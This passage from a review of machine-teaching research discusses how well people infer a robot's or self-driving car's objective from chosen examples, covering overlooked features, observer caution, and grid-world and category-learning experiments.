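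People know much more about traffic than about HIV treatment, so by this reasoning they should be able to infer something about a car's objective. They may also remember what the car did in similar traffic, and passengers could differ in how much they rely on each method. A teacher who can't tell which method a passenger uses could look for examples that suit both. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found in simulations that such examples exist in some domains, while in others only examples designed for the learner's method led to good predictions.

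## Observers who attend to different features than the robot

A set of examples is minimal only relative to a list of candidate objectives, which the designer of the lesson writes. A viewer who has never seen that list may suspect that the robot's objective depends on a feature the designer left out, or may overlook a feature it depends on.

### Mud beside a wall

When the delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, Lee and colleagues expect people to infer that it loses points for mud. But if every muddy square in the building lay beside a wall, the detour would also keep the robot away from the wall, and a viewer could just as well conclude that it avoids walls.

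This affects route B, which was a minimal set by itself when the only unknown was whether the penalty for mud was 1, 3 or 5 points. If the penalty is m points for mud and w points for a square beside a wall, each muddy square now has a total penalty of m + w. Route B is best whenever this sum is between 2 and 4, however the points are split between mud and wall.

A trip along dry squares beside a wall would distinguish the two. Suppose the robot crosses six such squares, although a detour of two extra steps would have kept it clear of the wall. It would have taken the detour if each of those squares carried a penalty of more than a third of a point.

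| Candidate objective | Best route in the muddy environment | Best route past the dry wall |
|---|---|---|
| Mud 1, wall 0 | A | Along the wall |
| Mud 3, wall 0 (true) | B | Along the wall |
| Mud 5, wall 0 | C | Along the wall |
| Mud 0, wall 3 | B | Detour |
| Mud 2, wall 1 | B | Detour |

A designer who never thought of walls lists only the first three candidates. All three lead to the same route past the dry wall, so this trip eliminates none of them and greedy selection does not pick it. With all five candidates listed, route B alone is no longer sufficient, but route B and the dry-wall trip together are.

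Adding redundant examples doesn't solve this problem. If the designer added ten more trips around mud, but all the mud lay beside walls, the viewer would still not know whether the robot avoids mud or walls. A random selection of trips might happen to include a wall with no mud beside it.

A viewer who thinks the robot avoids walls predicts every trip in this building correctly, because mud and walls occur together here. The mistake causes errors only when the robot moves to a building with dry walls or with mud away from walls, so a test in the first building would not reveal it.

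Designers can list more features, but this usually makes the lesson longer, and they can't list features they haven't thought of. They might find some of these if they ask a few viewers to explain their predictions before computing the examples.

### When observers overlook a feature

Huang simulated observers who ignored one of the five features in the self-driving car's objective, either acceleration or turning, as a passenger might fail to notice sudden braking or unnecessary lane changes. Huang reused the teaching sequences from the main study, which were computed for observers who consider all five features. An observer can't learn the weight of a feature they ignore, so Huang counted them as correct if they learned an objective with the true trade-offs among the other four, called the correct reduced objective.

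Teaching became much less effective. Almost no sequence taught the objective to the exact observer, who had previously learned it even from random examples. The car still drives according to all five features, so its trajectory is often not optimal under the correct reduced objective. When that happens, the exact observer discards the correct objective.

The delivery robot can show how this works. Suppose it also loses half a point for every turn, which the viewer doesn't notice, and mud costs 3 points. The robot comes to a single muddy square. Going around it would take two extra steps and four turns, at a cost of

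2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4

points, so the robot goes through the mud. The viewer thinks the detour would have cost only 2 points and concludes that mud costs no more than that. Of the three possible costs, only 1 survives. On the next trip, both routes have the same number of turns, and the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a muddy square. This rules out a cost of 1, and the viewer has no candidates left. A person might take the contradiction as a hint that they have overlooked something, but the exact observer can't add a feature to its list.

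Huang checked how often the examples would have looked different if the car had followed the correct reduced objective.

| Feature the observer ignores | Best trajectory changes | Maneuver type changes |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 50% of examples | 21% of examples |
| Turning | 50% of examples | 14% of examples |

These percentages may come from few examples, since 7, 3 and 2 out of 14 would give the same figures. If they are accurate, a longer lesson is more likely to make an exact observer reject the correct reduced objective. If each example independently has a 50 percent chance of contradicting that objective, an exact observer would still hold it after five examples only about 3 percent of the time. An observer who ignores acceleration and notices only maneuver types would still hold it 31 percent of the time.

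Approximate observers can sometimes avoid ruling out the true cost. A tolerant observer with a threshold of 1 point would watch the delivery robot go through the mud and still keep the true cost of 3, because under that cost the robot's choice looks only 1 point worse than the detour. But this observer would also keep the cost of 1 after both trips, so it would not learn which is right. In Huang's simulations, the examples chosen for the tolerant Euclidean observer held up slightly better than the others when observers ignored a feature. Observers no longer always learned best from the sequence chosen for their own kind.

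Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, prove that if a learner overlooks any feature that counts in the true objective, truly optimal behavior looks suboptimal under every objective the learner can express. We can picture all the feature totals the robot could achieve as a solid shape. The best behavior is a point on its surface, and the true weights determine which one. Ignoring a feature flattens the shape into a shadow. The best point then falls inside the shadow rather than on its edge, so some other behavior looks better whatever weights the learner gives the remaining features.

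The proof assumes that the shape is smooth. If the robot has a finite number of routes, the shape has corners, and a corner can land on the edge of the shadow and still look optimal. That is why a viewer who ignores turns can explain the robot's first trip through the mud by a cost of 1. Even on Huang's highway, half of the examples remained optimal. The theorem therefore describes what can happen when behavior varies continuously, but doesn't guarantee that every example will mislead. Haug and colleagues also prove that the apparent shortfall shrinks toward zero as the overlooked part of the objective becomes less important, so a tolerant enough observer could still find an objective that roughly fits.

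They give an example in which showing the best behavior isn't the safest way to teach. Five cells in a row are worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 point, and the learner recognizes only the middle cell. The best behavior is to move to the right end and alternate between the last two cells, which earns an average of 0.75 points per step. The learner sees only that the demonstrator stays away from the middle, so it might alternate between the two cells at the left end instead and average −0.75 points per step. If the demonstrator alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, it averages only 0.25 points per step, but a learner who goes left instead of right loses only 0.25 points per step.

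This helps a learner who has to perform the task, but it is of little use to a passenger who wants to predict the robot, because the demonstration shows something the robot would never do.

### When observers consider an extra feature

Huang also simulated the opposite mismatch, in which the car ignored acceleration or turning while the observers considered all five features. After Huang recomputed the examples for the simpler car, teaching worked as well as it had when car and observer used the same features. One reason is that an observer with an extra feature can still represent the true objective by giving that feature a weight of zero, while an observer who lacks a feature the car uses can't represent it.

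The scoring may also have helped. Huang accepted any weight on the extra feature as long as the trade-offs among the other four were right, and scored observers by their highest belief in any one such candidate. A passenger who wrongly thinks the car strongly avoids turning could therefore count as fully taught, but would be surprised when it changes lanes to pass someone. Huang acknowledges that in practice these beliefs might not all be equally acceptable.

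The same scoring would miss some mistakes about walls. Suppose a viewer has watched the delivery robot only in open ground and believes that it loses 3 points for mud and 2 for walls. The scoring would count this belief as correct because the trade-off between mud and steps is right, but the viewer would wrongly expect the robot to keep away from dry walls. A viewer who thinks that only walls matter would still be counted as wrong.

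Huang's result is also weak evidence against the wall argument because the highway simulation probably didn't have the same problem. Walls and mud always occur together in the building, but turning and acceleration are unlikely to vary exactly with another feature on the highway. A better test would use an extra feature that coincides with a real one in every example, then measure how well observers predict the robot in environments where the two no longer coincide.

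### When observers are more cautious than expected

An observer may consider the right features but need stronger evidence than the teacher expects. In Huang's simulations where the teacher misjudged observers' caution, those twice as cautious as assumed learned almost nothing from any sequence. Even those half as cautious as assumed couldn't learn from the random sequence.

In the earlier mud example, doubling the tolerant observer's threshold would make the lesson fail. With a threshold of 1, the observer learned the cost of mud from trips X and Y, each of which was 2 points worse than the best route under one of the wrong costs. With a threshold of 2, the observer would keep both wrong costs, even after seeing the trips repeated.

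For a gradual observer, twice the caution means half the rate λ at which belief falls, and the damage depends on the number of candidates. Suppose a lesson raises belief in the truth to 0.9 among 1,000 candidates, and the other 999 share the remaining 0.1 equally. Each wrong candidate is then about 0.00011 times as credible as the truth. Halving λ replaces this ratio by its square root, about 0.0105, and belief in the truth falls to

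1 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.0105) = 0.09

With only three candidates, it would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.68. Huang's simulations also had about 1,000 candidates, which may partly explain why a factor of two had such a large effect.

The simulations may exaggerate the harm to a passenger. Huang's score measures belief in exactly the right trade-offs, so an observer who considers fifty nearly identical objectives possible scores low even if all fifty lead to almost the same driving. These simulations show that the lessons depend heavily on assumptions about the observer, but none involved people, so they don't show how often people overlook a feature or how cautious they are.

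### What people notice in a robot's behavior

Huang suspects that participants in the driving study overlooked acceleration. This is plausible because they watched the car on video and couldn't feel it brake, as they could have in a simulator with force feedback. Simulated observers who ignored acceleration learned most from the tolerant Euclidean sequence, which also led to the highest scores among people in the first study. But simulated observers who noticed every feature also learned fairly well from that sequence, and the participants' choices and confidence ratings don't show what they were paying attention to.

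Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people how robots behave in two grid-world tasks and had 25 of them explain their predictions in writing. Fifteen most often wrote about features and their costs, four restated the task, two referred to earlier examples, three mostly commented on how confused or confident they were, and one fit no category.

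That share of people reasoning about features is larger than the 27 percent who described inference in Lage and colleagues' colored grid, but the two studies used different tasks and classified answers differently. Two people sorted Narayan's explanations and agreed on 78 percent of those they both read. Participants who reasoned about features also tended to predict better, but most of the groups they outperformed had only one to four members.

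We learn less from the study about features that people overlook. Narayan showed mud as yellow squares and recharge stations as green hexagons so that participants wouldn't rely on what they already knew. This simple world had little to notice besides the robot's features, whereas a street has many more things that a car might be reacting to.

People can also notice the right feature and misjudge its weight. Narayan examined wrong answers from an earlier study that had used the same lessons. On one test, most of those answers were consistent with believing that the penalty for mud was smaller than the penalty for two steps, so people sent the robot through mud that it would have avoided. Narayan also tested whether explaining their predictions, or correcting a wrong trajectory first, helps people. Neither had a significant effect on how well they predicted the robot, immediately or a day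 later, though a study this small could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) provides better evidence of people misreading a robot's features. Twelve people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug across a table. They knew that it should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and people. The robot had learned too little about one of these features. In one condition, it first carried the mug as it thought best, and participants then had to demonstrate whatever it seemed not to understand. They frequently emphasized the wrong feature, even though they had just heard all four. When a message named the feature instead, they overwhelmingly focused on it.

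This is only indirect evidence about passengers, because the participants were teaching the robot and each time saw one trajectory rather than a set of examples selected to make the feature clear. What they emphasized is also self-reported. Still, the evidence shows that people can know which features matter and be unable to tell from a robot's movement which one it is neglecting.

### Telling people what to watch

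If people overlook a feature, the teacher can tell them about it before showing any examples. Haug and colleagues propose a measure for deciding which feature to name, called the teaching risk. When a learner ignores whole features, the teaching risk is the length of the ignored part of the weight vector divided by the length of the whole vector. For the delivery robot, with weights of 1 for steps, 3 for mud and 0.5 for turns, a viewer who ignores turns has a risk of

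0.5 ÷ √(1² + 3² + 0.5²) = 0.16

A viewer who ignores only mud has a risk of 0.94, so if someone ignores both mud and turns, the teacher should mention mud first. However, the risk depends on the units. Counting turns in degrees would bring the risk of ignoring them close to zero without changing the robot's behavior, so the risks can be compared only if the features have similar scales.

In simulated grid worlds, a teaching algorithm that repeatedly named the feature that most reduced this risk taught learners better than one that named features at random. On a map with a few valuable cells and a few obstacles with large penalties, it usually named one of these first. The learners were programs that could use a new feature perfectly as soon as it was named.

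People may need more than the name of a feature. Merker and colleagues found that the message about the robot's uncertainty was ambiguous. When it mentioned the distance to the laptop, some participants moved the arm far away from it, while others brought the arm closer to show a safe working distance. The robot learned a better objective after the message than after a generic request or its own trajectory. But in the main comparison, the learning algorithm treated the named feature specially only in the condition with the message. When it did so in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

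A teacher could tell a passenger that the car tries to avoid harsh braking, then show examples of how much safety or speed it gives up to do so. An experiment could show two groups the same driving examples and tell only one group about braking. If the group told about braking predicted the car's behavior better, overlooked features would explain part of people's difficulty.

A more direct test could use the task in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), where participants had to find the event that made a simulated driver change its behavior, such as being in a certain lane near another car. The experimenters had planted the event, so they knew what participants were supposed to notice.

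## Grid-world experiments with examples adapted to people

Huang's driving studies did not use set cover to choose examples. Lage and colleagues used SCOT but cut or padded its sets to a fixed size. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) showed people SCOT's own examples and then tried several ways of making them easier to learn from. Their later experiments compare adapted sets only with one another, so the 2021 paper is the only one in the series with direct evidence on whether minimal sets teach people well.

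### Set-cover examples against less informative ones

The 2021 experiments used three tasks on small grids. In the delivery task, the robot earns 26 points for bringing a package to its destination, and loses 3 for entering mud and 1 for every action. In the second task, it can finish at either of two goals with different values. In the third, it loses fewer points for moving once it has picked up a skateboard. Plain shapes represented the mud and the skateboard. Participants knew which features affected the score and had to infer their weights.

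Lee and colleagues rated each example by the objectives it leaves possible, which form a patch on a sphere when the weight vector has a fixed length. A smaller patch means a more informative example. They sorted all possible examples (25,600 in the delivery task) into six clusters by the area of this patch.

The first experiment compared three sets of examples of the same size. One was SCOT's set, with three examples for the two-goal task and two for each of the others. Of the other two sets, one used examples from a cluster with medium information and the other used examples from a cluster with low information. The 54 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, formed three groups of 18. After watching the examples for a task, they drew the path they thought best in six new grids, two easy, two medium and two difficult.

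| Examples | Tests answered with a best path |
|---|---|
| SCOT's set | 61% |
| Medium information | 65% |
| Low information | 67% |

The differences were not significant (p = .30). The reported statistics imply that participants' scores had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With that spread, the 95 percent confidence interval for SCOT's set runs from about 14 points worse than the low-information set to 2 points better. This makes a large advantage for a minimal set unlikely, but it doesn't show that people learn less from one. Participants also tended to rate the more informative sets as less informative (r = −.28, p = .04).

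All three sets were the same size, so this experiment tests which examples to show, not how many. The low- and medium-information examples may also have had an advantage, because Lee and colleagues picked them for their simple and varied scenes. No group took the tests without seeing examples, so some correct answers may have come from sensible guesses, such as taking the shortest path.

### Adding examples to a minimal set

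In the second experiment, 108 people saw five examples per task, made up of SCOT's minimal set and two or three others. The paper doesn't compare these lessons with SCOT's set alone, but by its averages, people who saw five examples got about 64 percent of the tests right, against 61 percent for the 18 people who saw only SCOT's. Both experiments used the same tasks and drew tests from the same pool, and Lee and colleagues write that they randomly assigned people to all nine conditions across the two experiments.

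If scores varied as much as in the first experiment, the true effect of the added examples is between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 9. So a few extra examples may help a little, but they did not make a hard lesson clear. The benefit might be larger with better scenes, because half the people who saw five examples saw deliberately cluttered scenes.

The added examples may have changed how people reasoned. Two coders classified participants' optional comments about their thinking. Among people who had seen two or three examples, 32 percent of the classifications were inference about rewards and 27 percent were imitation. Among those who had seen five, 68 percent were inference and 12 percent were imitation. A very short lesson may give people too little information to infer the rewards, so they copy what they saw. But few participants left such comments, and the coders agreed on only 79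 percent of them.

### Did ordering the examples help?

The second experiment mainly tested the order of examples. Lee and colleagues expected SCOT's examples to overwhelm people, because each one sits close to the point where the robot would change its behavior. They therefore tested putting easier examples first, which educators call scaffolding. One group saw examples from easy to hard, and another from hard to easy. In the third group, all five examples were highly informative.

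Narayan later listed scaffolding among the proven techniques and wrote that Lee's group found it to improve people's predictions, but the 2021 paper reports no such improvement. The three participant groups had almost the same overall scores (p = .98), and the easy-to-hard group did worse than the third group on difficult tests, with 34 percent correct against 46 percent (p = .05). It did slightly better on easy tests (89 against 85 percent) and medium ones (69 against 62 percent), but not significantly. Narayan cites a 2022 study by Lee's group for the claim, but that study found no overall improvement either.

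The 2021 paper also contradicts itself about what the hard-to-easy group saw. It states that this group saw the easy-to-hard sequence in reverse, but also that every sequence ended with SCOT's examples, which are the hardest. If every sequence did end with SCOT's examples, the two groups differed only in the order of the first two or three examples, and their similar scores would be unsurprising.

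People seem to have done best on tests that resembled their examples. Those who had seen only highly informative examples did better on the difficult tests, and those who had seen a mixture did slightly better on the other tests. Lee and colleagues suggest that some participants were imitating the examples. In the highway task, people also did better on maneuver types they had already seen.

### Simpler scenes

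How the scenes looked mattered more than their order. For half the participants in the second experiment, the algorithm preferred grids without unnecessary mud and made each example look as much like the previous one as possible. If one more patch of mud changed the robot's route, a viewer could see what had caused the change. For the other half, the algorithm chose cluttered grids and made each one as different from the previous one as possible.

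On difficult tests, people who had seen the simple scenes got 45 percent right, compared with 31 percent for people who had seen scenes chosen to be confusing (p < .001). The groups did not differ significantly on easier tests or overall. The 14-point gap overstates what a teacher would gain by simplifying the scenes in a minimal set, because those scenes are not chosen to be confusing.

People found the simple sequences more puzzling and more tiring. One participant thought the same distance had appeared twice with different outcomes. Lee and colleagues did not let people rewatch the examples, and two grids that differ by one patch are easy to confuse. SCOT assumes an exact observer who never confuses them, so it does not avoid such pairs.

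### Examples that contradict what a viewer expects

Lee and colleagues concluded that the area of the patch is a poor measure of what people learn from an example. It assumes the viewer knows nothing yet, so an example scores just as highly the second time someone sees it. It also relies on SCOT's one-action changes to the robot's trip, which people are unlikely to consider.

Their 2022 study replaced these with expected alternatives, the trips a viewer would predict given what they currently believe. The algorithm samples several objectives that the viewer might hold and plans the best trip under each. It then compares each of these trips with what the robot does:

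θ · (μ_robot − μ_expected) ≥ 0

Here μ_robot and μ_expected are the feature totals of the two complete trips. If the trips are identical, the difference is zero and the viewer learns nothing. The algorithm picks the example that shrinks the region of possible weights the most, updates its estimate of the viewer's beliefs and repeats the search.

Suppose the viewer has seen the delivery robot take two extra steps to avoid one patch of mud, and so knows that the robot loses at least 2 points for crossing a patch. (The true penalty is 3.) The algorithm samples three beliefs that fit this, with penalties of 2.5, 5 and 8 points. It then considers which environment to show next, from candidates in which the direct route crosses one patch of mud and the detour varies in length.

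| Length of the detour | What the robot does | Expected if mud costs 2.5 | Expected if mud costs 5 | Expected if mud costs 8 | What the viewer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | Detour | Detour | Detour | Detour | Nothing new |
| 4 steps | Through the mud | Through the mud | Detour | Detour | Mud costs at most 4 |
| 6 steps | Through the mud | Through the mud | Through the mud | Detour | Mud costs at most 6 |
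| 10 steps | Through the mud | Through the mud | Through the mud | Through the mud | Nothing new |

The algorithm chooses the four-step detour, which gives the tightest limit and surprises a viewer who holds either of the two higher beliefs. Lee and colleagues use the same case, where a second patch of mud beside the first lengthens the detour.

SCOT can underestimate how informative this example is. In one of the alternatives it compares with the example, the robot steps aside, as if to avoid the mud, and then goes through mud anyway because its own policy recommends that from its new position. If both trips cross one patch of mud, the mud cancels out and the comparison shows only that extra steps are penalized. No viewer would expect such a trip, since a robot that minded the mud enough to step aside would have gone all the way around.

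### What happened on easy and difficult tests

Lee and colleagues tested the new method on 216 people and kept the data from 212. They compared it with their 2021 method, which orders examples from easy to hard, but not with an unmodified minimal set. They tested each method with and without feature scaffolding, which begins with examples about two features, such as mud and steps, and adds the third later. All four groups saw five examples in each of two tasks and seven in the third. An exact observer would have had equally little uncertainty after seeing any group's examples.

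With expected alternatives, people got 83 percent of the easy tests right, compared with 90 percent for the older method (p = .002). On difficult tests, they got 44 percent right, compared with 37 percent for the older method (p = .048). These effects roughly canceled out, and the methods did not differ significantly overall (p = .49). Feature scaffolding had no significant effect on its own (p = .18), perhaps because three features are few enough to learn at once.

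The four groups' separate scores suggest a more specific explanation for the loss on easy tests.

| How the examples were chosen | Features | Easy tests | Difficult tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | Together | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| 2021 method | Added gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Expected alternatives | Together | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Expected alternatives | Added gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |

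The only group that did badly on the easy tests saw examples chosen against their expectations, without a gradual introduction of features. When the lesson introduced features gradually, people who saw such examples did as well as anyone else. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few examples were too surprising. The results fit this explanation, because a lesson that starts with two features leaves less to be surprised about. But the drop could also have come from the less informative examples that Lee and colleagues gave the weak group in two of the tasks to keep all lessons the same length. Those examples provided about 70 percent of the maximum gain.

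People rated the new examples as more effortful, rewatched them slightly more often (1.23 viewings per example compared with 1.15) and took longer on the tests. Giving up a belief takes more effort than seeing it confirmed. In a doctoral thesis on the whole series, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) describes the results of this method as mixed.

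### A model of beliefs that wrong answers can change

The 2022 algorithm plans the whole lesson in advance and assumes that the viewer learns everything each example implies. If a viewer then fails a test, the exact rule can't represent the mistake because it has already discarded every objective that would explain it. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) replaces the exact rule with a particle filter. Each particle is one objective the viewer might believe, with a number for how plausible that belief is.

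Every example and every wrong answer gives an inequality n · θ ≥ 0, where n has length one. Particles that satisfy the inequality keep their full plausibility. The others lose more of it the further they are on the wrong side:

new plausibility ∝ old plausibility, if n · θ ≥ 0

new plausibility ∝ old plausibility × exp(κ × n · θ), if n · θ < 0

A larger κ penalizes violations of the inequality more severely. This resembles the gradual observer, but the penalty depends on how far the weights are from satisfying the inequality rather than on how many points the robot's trip falls short.

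Take the three beliefs about mud again, equally plausible at first, and let κ be 20 (an invented value). The viewer sees the robot go through the mud when the detour would take four steps. With the weights also scaled to length one, a belief that mud costs m points has

n · θ = (4 − m) ÷ (√17 × √(m² + 1))

This value is positive for 2.5, so the plausibility of that belief doesn't change. It is −0.048 for 5 and −0.12 for 8, which reduces the plausibility of those beliefs to 39 and 9 percent of what it was. After rescaling, the three beliefs have probabilities of 0.68, 0.26 and 0.06.

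The robot then gives the viewer a test with the same trade-off, and the viewer sends the robot on the four-step detour. That answer makes sense only if the viewer thinks the penalty for mud is at least 4 points, which reverses the inequality from the example. The belief in 2.5 keeps only 7 percent of its plausibility, and the probabilities become 0.12, 0.71 and 0.17. The model now represents the viewer as overestimating the penalty, which is the error the robot should correct. An exact observer would have been certain of 2.5 after the example and had no candidate left after the answer.

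When a few particles account for most of the plausibility, the filter draws new particles near them. If an answer contradicts nearly all the particles, the filter resets. Huang's simulated observers, by contrast, kept the same 1,000 candidates throughout.

### Further examples after a wrong answer

The lesson consists of small groups of related inequalities, such as a lower and an upper limit on the cost of mud. The robot shows examples for one group and then asks the viewer to predict its path in a new grid, which looks different and contains distracting clutter. If the answer is right, the robot moves on. If it is wrong, the lesson continues as follows:

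1. The robot shows the correct path next to the viewer's.
2. It compares the two paths to find the inequality the viewer got wrong, and shows a visually simple example of it.
3. It gives another test of the same inequality.
4. If the viewer fails again, it continues with tests and corrections, but no more examples, until the viewer gets one right.

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people and compared this full lesson with two others. One showed only examples, chosen in advance with the 2022 method. The other added tests and corrections, but no further examples after a mistake. No group saw a minimal set of examples. All three lessons had the same median number of examples and tests, 11 in the delivery task and 22 in the skateboard task, so the group without tests saw more examples.

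The measure was regret, the number of points by which a participant's path fell short of the best path. Unlike a count of correct paths, regret distinguishes a small detour from a serious mistake.

| Lesson | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.42 |
| Examples, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| Full lesson with further examples | 0.24 |

Regret was 43 percent lower after the full lesson than after examples alone (p = .027). Most of this difference came from the harder skateboard task, where regret was 0.33 after the full lesson and 0.62 after examples alone. In the delivery task, where each step deducts about 0.21 points after scaling, regret averaged 0.18 across all three groups, slightly less than one wasted step per test.

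This is the strongest result in the series, but it doesn't show that the further examples were responsible. Tests and corrections alone account for 0.13 of the 0.18 points of improvement, although the group that received them did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. Participants who took tests during the lesson had also practiced drawing paths, as the final tests required, while the examples-only group first drew paths in the final tests. Adding a fourth group that takes the same number of practice tests on randomly chosen grids could separate the effect of practice from the effect of adapting the lesson.

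Lee and colleagues excluded one participant from the full-lesson group for passing every test during the lesson, which left nothing to correct. The other 69 of the group's 70 people each failed at least one test. The tests were deliberately hard, but nearly everyone misunderstood something even though the examples came from a method designed for people and would have been sufficient for an exact observer. A robot that only showed its examples would not have detected these mistakes.

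The three groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the robot (p = .41), so these ratings would not have revealed the problem either. In the skateboard task, people who received tests and corrections without further examples found the lesson less usable than people who saw only examples. Several wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

Lee later compared the full lesson with telling people the numerical weights. People who received the numbers predicted the robot's behavior significantly less accurately, especially in the skateboard task, but found the numbers more usable. The comparison was exploratory and combined conditions from two studies.

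### Letting people choose examples or explain their answers

A robot can also let viewers ask for the examples they need. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, taught 24 people how a rescue robot, a navigation robot and a recycling robot behave. In one condition, an algorithm based on Huang's chose all the examples. In another, participants set up situations themselves and saw what the robot would do. A third condition let participants combine situations they set up with examples chosen by the researchers' own algorithm. Each lesson allowed up to 25 examples, each showing a single action.

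People who could choose some examples themselves and also saw the algorithm's choices had higher average scores than those who saw only the algorithm's choices, but the effect of the teaching method was not significant (p = .17 for predicting actions and p = .22 for ranking the robot's goals). The largest gap was in the recycling task, at 90 against 68 percent, with only eight people in each condition. Participants who chose all their own examples did about as well as those who had both kinds. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people may be better than a model at identifying what they have not yet understood. However, people won't ask about a feature they have never thought of. This study had no minimal set for comparison either.

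Narayan kept the examples fixed and changed what people did during the tests. All 39 participants saw the same lesson, taken from the 2024 study, so the experiment provides no evidence about minimality. A control group of 14 predicted the robot's path, and another 13 predicted it and explained their predictions. The remaining 12 saw a wrong path and had to explain the mistake, then give the correct path with a reason. Most of the wrong paths were common mistakes from the earlier study.

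Neither change significantly affected the number of correct paths, either immediately (p = .53) or when 30 people took a second test 24 to 36 hours later (p = .87). Narayan still suggests that both activities help people remember, because the two groups improved slightly between the tests while the control group got slightly worse. That difference was not significant either (p = .59 for correct paths and p = .23 for regret). Five of the 13 people who only explained their predictions did not return, compared with two in each of the other groups. If the first averages include people who later dropped out, part of the apparent improvement may be due to who came back.

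Participants who explained their predictions mostly by costs and trade-offs tended to do better than the rest, but people who had understood the robot may have had more to say about its costs. Narayan estimates that a study would need at least 20 and perhaps as many as 40 people per group to detect a benefit from explanations or wrong examples.

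## Experiments on teaching people categories

The later grid-world studies compared adapted lessons only with one another. Researchers teaching people to sort pictures into two categories have compared an adapted lesson with a set-cover lesson of the same length. Learning to sort pictures is simpler than learning a robot's objective, because every example is shown with its correct category.

### A set-cover teacher against a more cautious one

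Singla and colleagues plan lessons for a learner who holds one guess at a time and switches when an example contradicts it. Each contradiction multiplies the belief in a wrong rule h by

1 ÷ (1 + exp(α × |h(x)|))

Here |h(x)| is the confidence with which rule h puts item x in the wrong category, and α sets how strongly the learner reacts to a contradiction. With α = 2, a rule keeps 45 percent of its credibility after a contradiction at a confidence of 0.1, and 2 percent after one at a confidence of 2. If α is infinite, a single contradiction eliminates the rule, as it does for the exact observer.

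The STRICT algorithm multiplies the learner's remaining belief in each wrong rule by the share of items that rule gets wrong, and adds up the results. It picks the example that lowers this sum the most, so it first targets rules that are both credible and often wrong. The proven limit on how many examples it needs is loose. With eight equally likely rules and a target error of 10 percent, the limit is 4.4 times the number of examples the best possible teacher would need to reach an error of 0.6 percent.

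The experiments on Mechanical Turk provide better evidence. They covered three tasks:

| Task | Rules the teacher considered | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tell two invented insect species apart by the size and color of their heads | Eight clusters of rules that use, ignore or reverse each feature | 780 |
| Tell butterflies from moths | 15 rules inferred from other workers' answers, plus the best rule | 300 |
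| Spot an endangered woodpecker among three species | 339 rules based on features such as a red crown | 520 |

For the butterflies, 60 other workers had first sorted the teaching images without a lesson. A program used their answers to estimate which features people seemed to use and what rule each worker followed. The teacher's list therefore contained mistakes people had made, whereas the designer of a robot lesson usually has to guess what mistakes people will make.

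During the lesson, workers guessed the category of each image and then saw the correct answer. Afterwards they sorted 10 or 16 new images without feedback. Lesson length varied between groups, and the images were chosen by STRICT, at random, or by a set-cover teacher that assumed an exact observer. Once the set-cover teacher calculated that no wrong rule was left, it filled the rest of the lesson with random images.

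Workers taught by STRICT made fewer errors than those taught by set cover in all three tasks. The difference was significant for the insects (p = .05) and the woodpeckers (p = .002), but Singla and colleagues report no test for the butterflies. When they compared STRICT with random images, the p-values were .05 for the insects and .07 for the woodpeckers. They show the error rates only in graphs and give no numbers for the size of the advantage.

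This comparison avoids a weakness of the driving experiment, where the exact model's group saw one example and the others saw several. Here both lessons were equally long, so the teacher that assumed an exact observer chose worse examples. STRICT's advantage could come from returning to wrong rules that it has already contradicted, or from beginning with easy images, while set cover begins with difficult ones.

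The p-values also rest on few observations, because the test compares the average scores of groups whose lessons had the same length. The 780 workers in the insect task formed 13 groups of 60, which would fit one untaught group and 12 taught groups (three teachers, each with four lesson lengths). If so, the test compared only four pairs of averages. Greedy selection also builds longer lessons by adding examples to shorter ones, so the four pairs mostly retest the same two sequences.

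In simulations of the insect task, where the learner's true α was 1, 2 or 3, STRICT did as well with any assumed α from 1 to 5 as with the true value. Huang's driving lessons were far more sensitive to errors in the assumed value, perhaps because someone learning categories can sort most items correctly without learning the exact trade-offs.

### Two lines on either side of a boundary

The simplest category task shows why the most informative examples can be hard to learn from. Suppose people sort horizontal lines into short and long. Lengths run from 0 to 1, and the boundary is at 0.5. From a short line of 0.49 and a long line of 0.51, an observer who perceives length exactly can infer that the boundary lies between these two lengths. If the lesson needs no more precision than that, these two examples are a minimal set.

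A person who remembers lengths imprecisely may not remember which line was longer. If each remembered length has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the person recalls the two lines in the wrong order 39 percent of the time. With lines of 0.3 and 0.7, the person practically never makes that mistake.

But the clearer pair gives an exact observer much less information, because it leaves every boundary between 0.3 and 0.7 possible. It works for a person who assumes the boundary is halfway between the examples, but only if the teacher has placed both examples the same distance from it. Given lines of 0.3 and 0.9, the same person would put the boundary at 0.6.

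Singla and colleagues' model does not always favor clear examples either. Suppose the only question is where the boundary lies, and the learner thinks it is at 0.6. A line of 0.51 labeled "long" contradicts this belief more strongly than one of 0.59, and a line of 0.8 doesn't contradict it at all. STRICT would therefore also choose lines next to the true boundary and keep showing similar ones. Obvious examples help this learner correct bigger mistakes, such as believing that the small-headed species has large heads. So a teacher has to know whether people have the wrong idea of the category or just forget what they saw.

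### A learner who recalls only some examples

Giguère and Love (2013), in *Limits in decision making arise from limits in memory retrieval*, argue that people decide by retrieving a few relevant memories, and that this adds noise to their decisions that training cannot remove. Patil, Zhu and colleagues, in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, looked for the best training set for such a learner.

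Their learner stores every line and judges a new one by its similarity to the stored ones. Let L be its total similarity to the stored long lines and S its total similarity to the stored short lines. The learner calls the new line long with probability

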